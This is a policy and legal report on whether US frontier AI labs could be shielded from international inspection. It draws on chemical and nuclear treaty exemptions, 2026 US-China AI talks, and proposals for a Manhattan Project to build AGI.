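# US AI Labs as National Security Assets: Defense Contracts, Nationalization Proposals and International Inspection

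## International inspection of AI labs and the United States position

In an international inspection, a treaty body or another state checks that a country is keeping an agreement it has made, by visiting sites or using its own instruments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material this way, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants. No treaty provides for inspecting the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence, although researchers have worked on designs for an inspection system for several years and the heads of some of these companies have asked for parts of one.

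Since 2024 the United States has also tied those companies to its national security. Several hold defense contracts, advisers to Congress have proposed a government effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks), and the Department of Energy has started a science program around AI. If governments ever sign an inspection treaty, the United States could argue that these ties exempt a lab from inspection. Its nuclear safeguards agreements with the IAEA and the 1998 law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention both contain national security exclusions, which let a state keep inspectors away from places it considers important to its security.

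### What there is to inspect

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Their staff mostly work in offices, while the computing, including training, happens in data centers. These are large halls of specialized chips that may be in another state or country and may belong to a different firm. During training, software runs huge amounts of text and other data through a model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers that determine its output, called the model weights. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Before release, staff and sometimes outside testers check the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological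 weapon or break into a computer network.

An inspector would want to know which chips exist and where they are, what the company trained on them, how it tested the result, and who holds the weights. Chips are the easiest of these, since they are physical objects, they come from few manufacturers, and in large numbers they draw a great deal of power. They also give a handle on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, which many proposals use as the basis for limits:

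training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually reached × seconds of training

Ten thousand chips rated at 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An inspector who knew how many chips a site had, how fast they were and how long they had run could therefore calculate the most computation a company could have used for training there, without reading its code.

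However, the ceiling is little guide to what the chips did. The same machines that train a new model can spend the month answering customers' questions, and a company can split one training run across several sites. Tests are harder still to inspect, because judging them requires either the company's records or a chance to try the model. Weights may be the hardest, because someone can copy them without anything going missing from the inventory. Inspectors need more access to the company's own systems as they move from chips towards weights, and those systems hold its commercial secrets and would hold any government secrets.

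### Proposals for an inspectorate

Proposals differ mainly in whom they would inspect. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested an agency modeled on the IAEA that could inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards at any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, instead proposes an international body that would examine governments. It would certify that each country's regulator enforces minimum standards, and other countries would restrict AI trade with any country that failed. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superhuman AI, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would cap training compute and require large groups of chips to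 be kept in declared, monitored facilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the newest proposal at the UN Security Council in September 2026. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), he wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system.

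These proposals differ in how much inspectors would need to know about a lab's defense work. An auditor under the Trager proposal would spend most of the time with officials, and the lab's military contracts might never come up. Monitors under the 2025 draft treaty would need to know about every large group of chips, including any that the lab runs for the Pentagon.

Some objections come from outside the security world. Roytburg points out that heavy testing and verification suit the few companies rich enough to comply. At the same Security Council meeting, Pakistan warned against safety measures that become a way to deny technology to others. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China pitched that body to developing countries as a way to share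 AI, not to inspect it. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which the United States signed in September 2024, creates obligations, but it relies on states to oversee their own companies and report on what they have done, and it lets them exempt activities that protect their national security.

### The national authority

A treaty binds states, so inspectors seldom deal with a company without the government's involvement. Each state names a national authority, the government office through which the treaty body deals with companies in that country. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to have one. Under an AI treaty, this office would probably collect the labs' declarations of chips and training runs, pass them to the inspectorate, receive notice of visits, and send escorts with the inspectors.

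Much of a national authority's work would help international inspectors. A national authority can fine a company in San Francisco or obtain a warrant against it if its legislature has given it the power, whereas an international agency cannot. It would also be better placed to find out which firm leases which data center, which could take an outsider months.

The national authority that forwards the declaration also has the first say on which buildings and machines belong in it. Its escorts apply managed access, the rules that let a site cover or remove secrets unrelated to the treaty before inspectors enter. The authority is also part of a government that may be one of the lab's larger customers. A defense ministry that runs a lab's model on its own networks has good reason to want a narrow declaration. It would press the national authority for one, and the inspectors might never learn that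 it had done so.

### What the United States has said

The US government has publicly and repeatedly rejected international control of AI. On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration did not object to verification as such. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of an AI verification system.

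In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful handling.

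"SI" stands for "super intelligence". Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", and on 29 September 2026 the administration directed US agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability. In an American document from late 2026, "SI" means AI in general, including products already on sale, so a commitment about "SI" covers more than it would under the older meaning.

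The international commitments on AI that the United States did make that autumn were mostly about limiting outsiders' access to technology. On 15 November it signed a declaration in San Francisco with nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. A day later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, a measure aimed at Chinese firms that rent computing power abroad.

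### The dialogue with China

Talks with China have gone further than the speeches suggest, though from a low base. During the summer, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the two governments to try to agree on basic terms such as a definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. An inspectorate would need that definition to decide which companies to visit. A week before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", but that the two presidents could at least acknowledge the risks to both countries. Mutual distrust is part of the difficulty. According to the same report, the United States accuses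 China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the capabilities of American AI systems, and China accuses the United States of trying to build a monopoly. Given these accusations, many in Washington would suspect a Chinese inspector in an American lab of trying to steal its technology.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks for the United States. Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before the two presidents met in Washington, and said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, although Biden administration officials had held AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024.

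On 25 September the White House announced in a fact sheet that the United States and China had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to establish a channel for communicating about SI incidents (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. But the Chinese State Council's version refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", according to a comparison of the two versions in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference probably does no harm while the two sides only talk, but under a treaty with inspectors, someone would have to settle whether the two terms cover the same systems.

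The Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House gave no starting date for the US-China communication channel on AI incidents. It was also unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what information each side would provide.

Bessent gave the fullest account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He still described the direct channel for alerts about serious incidents as something the two governments had agreed to establish. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the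 differences between the countries.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included this. China's foreign ministry spoke only of guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control, without naming limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. A narrower precedent is the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans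 in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the new understanding. Compliance would be hard to check even between friendly states, since the evidence would be inside military command systems.

Little had changed by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in the middle of the month, at the G20 summit in Miami. The two militaries were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, and differing views within the US administration had slowed even that, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

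None of these arrangements is inspection, because none allows officials from either country to count chips, read training logs or test models in the other's labs. In the dialogue, each government hears the other's views. Through the exchange of practices, it would learn how the other says it tests models, and through the channel, it would learn of incidents the other chose to report. Some of this could help a later inspectorate, since inspectors need agreed test methods and could cite a reported incident when requesting a visit. But Amodei's sequence put verification before the alert system, and the United States and China have moved to alerts without verification.

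It is harder to say how firmly the American position excludes inspection. Kratsios and Trump objected to international bodies and "globalist" rules, but two governments can inspect each other without such a body, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at missile sites under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Trump said on 20 November that the United States and China could set up safeguards for the technology together. It cites CBS News for his next remark: "Whoever wins SI wins." These remarks leave room for a bilateral arrangement, though perhaps only a little.

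This is one administration's policy, and a later president could reverse it in a speech. Contracts, secrecy rules and statutes take longer to undo and could still be in force when inspectors arrived. They also differ greatly in how much they would close to inspection. A contract for work with classified information, which is restricted to people with a security clearance and a need to know it, might close one network and the offices of the staff who use it, while inspectors could still count the chips in the main data center as easily as before. A statute that let the government take over the data center could close that too. An assessment of each American measure therefore has to establish what it would close to inspectors, under what legal power, and what would stay open.

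## US exemptions from chemical and nuclear inspections

Foreign inspectors already visit private companies in the United States. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspected its first American industrial plant in May 2000, and the IAEA has had the right to inspect some American nuclear facilities since 1980. To protect secrets, Congress passed a law that lets the President refuse a chemical inspection. The United States also agreed in writing with the IAEA that certain activities would be off limits to nuclear inspectors. An American negotiator who wanted to shield an AI lab could copy either approach.

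### Which chemical plants inspectors can visit

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but many of the chemicals used to make them also go into pesticides, plastics and medicines. Member countries therefore declare the civilian plants that handle enough of these chemicals, and the OPCW inspects some of these plants to check the declarations. American companies send their declarations to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the government passes them on to the OPCW.

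The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* lists the annual amounts above which a plant can be inspected. The threshold is 100 grams for Schedule 1 chemicals, which countries have developed or used as weapons. It is 10 metric tons for most Schedule 2 chemicals and 200 metric tons for Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in bulk. A catch-all category covers plants that make more than 200 metric tons a year of other organic chemicals, because some of them could switch to making something dangerous.

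At this first stage, companies choose the boundary of the "plant site" they declare. It need not follow the property fence, but they have to explain it to BIS. They can also remove a plant from the list if its output has dropped. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* page, a company should file a form by 14 December for a catch-all plant that will make no more than 200 metric tons in 2026. This spares the plant a possible inspection in the first three months of 2027, before the United States sends the OPCW its declaration for 2026. A treaty that limited training compute would need similar rules for data centers that change size or use.

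Inspectors rarely visit most declared plants. OPCW (2025) counted 5,072 inspectable facilities in 80 countries at the end of 2024 and carried out 200 industry inspections that year. It inspected 11 of the 28 Schedule 1 facilities but only 137 of the 4,441 in the catch-all group. At that rate, inspectors would visit a plant in that group about once every 32 years on average.

### From notice to final report

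A routine inspection begins when the OPCW notifies the US National Authority, the State Department. The government could stop the visit at this point, since *22 U.S.C. § 6723* prohibits any inspection that the National Authority has not authorized. The President can also object to individual inspectors, a right the Convention gives every member. Under *Title 22*, he must give great weight to a reasonable belief that the person has taken part in terrorism, has committed what would be a felony in the United States, or would pose a risk to the country's "national security or economic well-being". No court can review the objection.

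The State Department must then send the company a written notice within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. At the same time, BIS asks the company whether it consents to the inspection and whether it wants help preparing.

Under the U.S. Code, the company can refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason". If it does, the government needs an administrative search warrant before inspectors can enter. To get one, officials must swear that the Convention is in force, that the plant is subject to routine inspection, and that the OPCW chose it by the agreed procedure. They must also describe what the inspectors will search, and when. They do not have to show that the company did anything wrong, and a judge who receives a proper affidavit must issue the warrant promptly. Normally the judge hears only the government's side.

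For Schedule 3 and catch-all plants, the affidavit must also show that the inspection will not bring the year's total for such plants above 20. The Convention sets the same limit for every country.

A company that withholds consent can therefore delay a routine inspection but probably cannot prevent one that the government wants. Once the government has a warrant, willfully refusing entry or obstructing the inspectors is illegal. But the law provides only that the government "may seek" a warrant, so officials who did not want inspectors inside a particular plant could leave the company's refusal unchallenged, at least under this part of American law.

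A US host team accompanies the inspectors. BIS leads the team unless the Department of Energy or the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) owns or leases the plant. An FBI special agent must also accompany the inspectors. The law bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from the visit, presumably so that companies need not fear that a treaty inspection will lead to a pollution or safety case. If the company asks for help, the host team arrives early to review the records and plan the visit.

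The company first briefs the inspectors for up to three hours. After the briefing, they have 24 hours at a Schedule 3 or catch-all plant and 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant, unless the host team agrees to more after consulting the company. They usually tour the site by vehicle, then follow the production lines on foot to look at storage areas, the outside of reaction vessels, control equipment and waste handling. They also compare production logs, inventories and shipping records with the declaration.

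Managed access affects almost every part of the tour. The handbook suggests blacking out unrelated parts of documents, covering equipment, logging off computers, limiting how many inspectors enter a room, and planning routes that avoid sensitive areas. The host team leader decides whether a request for access is reasonable. Companies have to identify their own business secrets, and the host team treats information as confidential only when told to. The government protects national security information and export-controlled technology itself.

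The law also exempts several kinds of records from inspection, including financial, pricing, personnel, patent and research data, unless the Convention requires access to them. This hardly hinders chemical inspectors, who can learn most of what they need from production records. But an AI lab would probably call its training code and experiment logs research data. If Congress copied this list into a law on AI inspections, inspectors could see such records only if the treaty required it, so their access would depend on how precisely the treaty set out what they needed to see.

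At the end, the inspectors draft their preliminary findings. The host team reviews the draft with the company and suggests corrections, and the leaders of both teams sign it. The OPCW sends the final report to the National Authority about two weeks after the inspectors return. Inspections are not graded pass or fail. In the 200 inspections worldwide in 2024, the OPCW recorded no uncertainties, though 11 raised issues that needed further attention. In 108, inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Three other visits were to plants that turned out not to be inspectable because of declaration errors.

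### Samples that cannot leave the country

Inspectors can ask for chemical samples, but American law forbids sending any sample taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad. In 1997 the Senate made this a condition for ratifying the Convention. The company decides whether its own staff, the inspectors or someone else takes the sample.

Under the Convention, when a sample needs analysis away from the site, the OPCW is supposed to choose from a network of approved laboratories in many countries, so that no government has to trust a rival's chemists. If the sample has to stay in the United States, it can be analyzed only at the plant or in an American laboratory, and the approved American laboratories, such as the Army's at Edgewood in Maryland, belong to the government. Another country might therefore not accept a result that cleared an American plant.

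The ban has had little effect on routine inspections, since only six of the 200 inspections in 2024 involved sampling. It would matter more after an accusation of cheating.

The nearest equivalent for AI would be a rule that inspectors may not take model weights or training logs out of the country. The case for such a rule is stronger than for chemicals, because anyone with a copy of the weights has the whole model, while a sample from a pesticide plant reveals much less. Inspectors could still run tests on computers inside the United States, but both sides would have to trust those computers.

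### The President's right to refuse

Besides routine visits, the Convention provides for challenge inspections. Any member that suspects cheating can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused country cannot veto the inspection, but it may use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to the Convention. Wherever it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

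American law makes a challenge inspection of an unwilling company much harder than a routine one. The government needs a criminal search warrant, so it must show a judge probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. A foreign government's suspicion might not meet that standard, especially if the evidence came from spies it did not want to expose. The Convention allows a country to take its constitutional rules on searches into account when it grants access. The warrant requirement protects private owners, so officials could consent to an inspection of a site that the government owns.

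The broadest exemption is section 307 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, codified at 22 U.S.C. § 6727. It provides that, "[c]onsistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", the President "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country.

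This power is broad. "Any facility" covers both private and government sites, and the section does not distinguish between routine and challenge inspections. The President need only find that the inspection *may* pose a threat. The section does not require him to give the OPCW a reason, offer it another way to verify compliance, or get anyone's approval.

There is no public record of a President using this power to refuse an inspection. Presidents have had little occasion to, because no country had requested a challenge inspection anywhere by the end of 2024. The President must send Congress a classified and an unclassified report each year on inspections in the United States. The reports must include the number of inspections and, under *22 U.S.C. § 6728*, the number of inspectors the United States has barred. A refusal might appear only in the classified version, although refusing an OPCW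 request would be hard to keep secret.

Routine inspections, meanwhile, have become ordinary. The Bureau of Industry and Security had hosted 67 industry inspections by February 2006. In 2008 it put the pace at about one a month, which suggests that the hundredth took place late that year. The bureau marked the hundredth inspection with a ceremony for the OPCW. If the pace of one a month had held, the total would now be a little over 300, but it is probably lower because inspections worldwide fell by about two-thirds in 2020 and had not fully recovered by 2024. The number of plants inspected may be smaller still, since some may have had more than one inspection.

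### Does the exception break the treaty?

The main objection to section 307 is that the Convention does not allow it. The treaty requires members to admit challenge inspections. They can protect their secrets through managed access, but they cannot keep inspectors out altogether. The treaty also forbids reservations to its articles, so a country cannot join while exempting itself from some of them. A country also cannot normally use its own laws to excuse a breach of a treaty. A President who used section 307 to refuse a valid challenge request would be acting lawfully under US law but, on this view, breaking an international obligation.

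Two chemical weapons specialists, Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center and Jonathan Tucker, warned that other governments would copy the American exemptions. Such a law would help a country that was hiding a weapons program, and the United States would be badly placed to object.

Defenders' political argument for these protections is that without such concessions, the Senate might have rejected the Chemical Weapons Convention and left the world's largest chemical industry outside the inspection system. Approval required a two-thirds vote, and opponents, including Foreign Relations Committee chairman Jesse Helms, argued that foreign inspectors would steal industrial and military secrets and violate the constitutional rights of American companies. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, after attaching 28 conditions. The first required the President to inform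 the other members that the Senate reserved the right to attach reservations despite the treaty's ban on them (U.S. Senate, 1997).

In practice, any President who believed an inspection would seriously damage national security would refuse it whatever the law said. Section 307 allows the President to refuse but does not require it, and its opening phrase ties this power to the aim of eliminating chemical weapons.

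I find the political answer more convincing for the warrant rules and the sample ban than for section 307. The Senate included those two among its conditions for ratification in April 1997. Section 307 became law eighteen months later, after the United States had joined, so ratification no longer depended on it.

Defenders of the exception can reply that the government could not make companies declare anything until Congress passed a law implementing the Convention, and that Congress might not have passed one without the exception. The United States sent its first industry declarations only in March 2000, almost three years after the Convention took effect.

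So far, neither the fears of the 1990s nor the critics' worst predictions have come true. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) knew of no loss of confidential business information after eight years of inspections. The government's own assessment, in the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), is that it is in full compliance on commercial plants. But nobody has yet requested the kind of inspection the exception was meant for, one that the United States badly wanted to avoid.

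### The nuclear exclusion

The nuclear exemption is older, dating to the negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in the 1960s, and other countries agreed to it. The treaty divides its members into five nuclear-weapon states, which had tested a nuclear device before 1967, and non-nuclear-weapon states. Only the non-nuclear-weapon states have to accept safeguards, the accounting rules and inspections that the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

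Industrialized countries without nuclear weapons disliked this arrangement, partly because their nuclear companies would have to admit inspectors while their American competitors would not. By late 1967 the dispute was holding up the treaty. On 2 December President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all nuclear activities in the United States except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer.

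Johnson's phrase became the basis of the safeguards agreement that the United States signed in 1977. Under the *Protocol to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the IAEA, the United States keeps a list of facilities that are not associated with activities of direct national security significance, and the IAEA chooses from it. More than 200 facilities licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have been on the list. Shortly before 2009, the IAEA was receiving accounting data from only four facilities it had selected. The IAEA has a limited budget and little reason to spend it checking for secret weapons production in a country that already has thousands of warheads.

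The IAEA wrote a model Additional Protocol in 1997 to help it find nuclear activities that a country had not declared, which the older agreements were poorly suited to do. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The United States signed its own version on 12 June 1998, but that version did not take effect until January 2009. Its text is an addendum to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 18 November 1977*.

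The American version keeps nearly all of the model and adds an exclusion. In Article 1.b, the United States agrees to apply the protocol "excluding only instances where its application would result in access" by the IAEA to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or locations or information associated with those activities. The United States decides what qualifies, because the protocol gives the IAEA no say. The implementing law, codified in the U.S. Code, describes this as protecting an American right.

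The phrase "associated with" makes the exclusion considerably broader than the word "direct" suggests. An ordinary office can qualify if its staff handle information about an excluded activity.

Article 1.c lets the United States use managed access for activities of direct national security significance, so officials can admit inspectors to part of a site instead of excluding them from all of it. The State Department's letter in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) mentions a separate arrangement with the IAEA that sets out some, but not all, of the measures the United States intended to use. The United States can also use managed access for ordinary reasons, such as protecting commercial secrets, but then it must not stop the IAEA from doing what it needs to establish that a location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

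IAEA inspectors have made few visits under the Additional Protocol. They have done more under the 1977 agreement, first at civilian reactors and fuel plants and later at nuclear weapons program sites. In the 1990s the United States let them monitor some of the uranium and plutonium that its military no longer needed, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Hanford in Washington State and Rocky Flats in Colorado. They later monitored surplus plutonium at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. These sites did secret work, but the government could separate one store of material from the rest and open it to inspectors. Similarly, an AI lab with a defense contract could still be partly open to inspection if the government was willing to separate the secret work.

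### Why other countries could not get the same exclusion

Countries without nuclear weapons have promised never to make them, and the IAEA checks that all their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. If a government could exclude from inspection anything it considered important to national security, it could exclude a bomb program. These countries can restrict what inspectors see through managed access, but only if the IAEA can still reach a conclusion. They can also withdraw material from safeguards for non-explosive military uses, such as submarine fuel, but must first make an arrangement with the IAEA.

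None of this applies to the United States, which the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons. Inspections there show other countries that American companies bear some of the same burden, and they may help the IAEA trace exports. They were never meant to prove that the United States has no secret weapons work, so the exclusion does little to weaken the treaty's purpose.

The American nuclear exclusion is a weak precedent for AI because no treaty divides countries into those that may build the most advanced AI and those that may not. If a future treaty did, and put the United States in the first group, an American exclusion would make sense for the same reason as the nuclear one. But most proposals for limits on training compute would bind both the United States and China, because their companies train the largest models. An exclusion that let either government hide a large training run would defeat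 such a treaty, much as a similar exclusion would defeat nuclear safeguards in a country without nuclear weapons.

### Refusing a visit or excluding a site in advance

Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips, and 5,000 of them serve a classified Pentagon network. If the United States followed the chemical model, the lab would declare all 100,000. When inspectors asked to visit, the host team would probably try to use managed access to keep them away from the classified section. If that did not protect the section well enough, the President could refuse the inspection. The other countries would know that he had refused, how many chips the site had declared, and roughly how much computing they could not check. They could protest or refuse inspections themselves.

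Under the nuclear model, the government could leave the 5,000 chips out of the declaration from the start. The inspectors would count 95,000 and might never learn of the others. The United States would not be breaking the agreement, and no President would have to take responsibility for a refusal. If officials decided that the whole building was "associated with" the classified work, they could leave out the other 95,000 as well.

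Even the smaller omission could matter. If 5,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second and run at 40 percent of that speed, together they can do about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is more than the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

A refusal is usually better for an inspectorate than an exclusion, because a refusal shows inspectors where the gap is. A government with secrets to keep would tend to prefer an exclusion for the same reason. A treaty could combine parts of both by requiring countries to declare the size of every site, including those inspectors may not enter, and to offer other evidence about what happens there. The Convention's rules on challenge inspections already call for such evidence when a country gives less than full access, but section 307 does not.

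### Security clauses in European AI law

The two main European agreements on AI also make exceptions for security, although neither sends international inspectors into labs. Countries can exempt activities from the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on national security grounds, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. A separate paragraph of the convention excludes matters of national defense altogether. In practice, each government would decide for itself which activities qualify, as the United States does under the Additional Protocol.

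The EU's AI Act has a narrower exemption, which covers AI systems that companies or governments supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Most of what a frontier lab sells would not qualify. If a company offers the same system to the public and to an army, the Act still applies to the civilian side. It also applies to a military system that someone later puts to civilian use.

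The word "exclusively" in an inspection treaty would prevent a lab from exempting its commercial models by signing a defense contract. The lab could still build a separate, exempt version for the military. Inspectors would then need a way to check whether the computing the lab attributed to that version was really used for it.

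## Proposals for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

An exemption for military work would cover far more of a frontier lab's work if the government took over AGI development and ran it as a defense program. Since 2024, several Americans have predicted or proposed such a program, usually comparing it to the Manhattan Project, the secret effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

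The comparison between AGI development and the Manhattan Project predates ChatGPT. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) argued that AGI research might at some point be understood well enough for a crash program to greatly shorten the remaining work. If governments believed that this point had passed, their interest in openness and international cooperation might change rather suddenly. Even if they were wrong, they would have a reason to keep inspectors out.

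### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, in June 2024. He expected AGI around 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. In one of the essays, *The Project*, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. This was mainly a forecast, though he also thought a government project was the least bad option.

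He expected Washington to act as it did on Covid in March 2020, when weeks of neglect gave way to drastic measures. AI models would first improve enough to start automating the work of software engineers. A frightening demonstration would follow, perhaps of a model that helped novices make biological weapons, and the country might also discover that China had infiltrated the leading labs. Scientists, executives and officials would come to agree that AGI was close, and around 2026 or 2027 they would start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, the labs would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.

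A government AGI project need not mean nationalizing the labs. Aschenbrenner thought the labs, the big cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture through defense contracts, and that the Pentagon might deal with the venture much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Most of Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the original Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner thought the government should not repeat that, and suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

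Aschenbrenner wanted far more secrecy towards everyone else. *Lock Down the Labs*, another essay in the series, lists what it would take to stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing model weights and training methods. Data centers would have no connection to outside networks and would be guarded like the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities, sealed rooms for handling very secret material), under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. He wanted the same protection for data centers that run finished models as for those that train them, which would close many more chips to inspectors than a rule covering only training.

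He also proposed international agreements, but most of them would come late in his plan. The democracies would first form a close alliance, which *Situational Awareness* compares to the Quebec Agreement, the secret 1943 pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the bomb. The allies would then offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects, an arrangement modeled on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An early safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him. In *The Free World Must Prevail* he argued that a country that cheated could gain a decisive lead within months, so each side would expect the other to cheat. He thought the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. On that schedule, international inspections would mostly begin after the race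 was over and would apply mainly to the countries that had lost.

Critics disputed both the timeline for AGI and the conclusion that the government would take over its development. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the case for AGI by 2027 depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that AGI may come soon and matter greatly to military competition, but denies that a government takeover follows. It cites electricity, aerospace and the internet, which were important to the military but developed largely in private hands. A reader replied in a comment that those industries had no single difficult step that a government could seize or monitor, like uranium enrichment for the bomb. If very large training clusters are such a step, they make both a takeover and inspection easier.

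The labs were still separate companies in autumn 2026. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong.

### The draft order and the Commission's recommendation

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump, then a candidate, were drafting an executive order to launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology. The draft also called for a review of burdensome regulations and for "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. The draft proposed several military projects rather than a single effort to build AGI. The AI order Trump signed in his first week back in office called for a review of Biden's AI policies and for an action plan, but launched no Manhattan Projects.

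The proposal for a single AGI project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China. It was the first of 32 recommendations in the Commission's November 2024 *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted for. The Commission asked Congress to create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to try to reach AGI first. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition is more demanding than most, since a system that only matched a good professional would not meet it.

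The recommendation called for Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Federal agencies can usually commit only money that Congress has already appropriated, often a year at a time, and a company is more likely to build a data center for the government if it can expect several years of payments. The recommendation also called for Congress to direct the Secretary of Defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", so that the project's orders would take priority over others.

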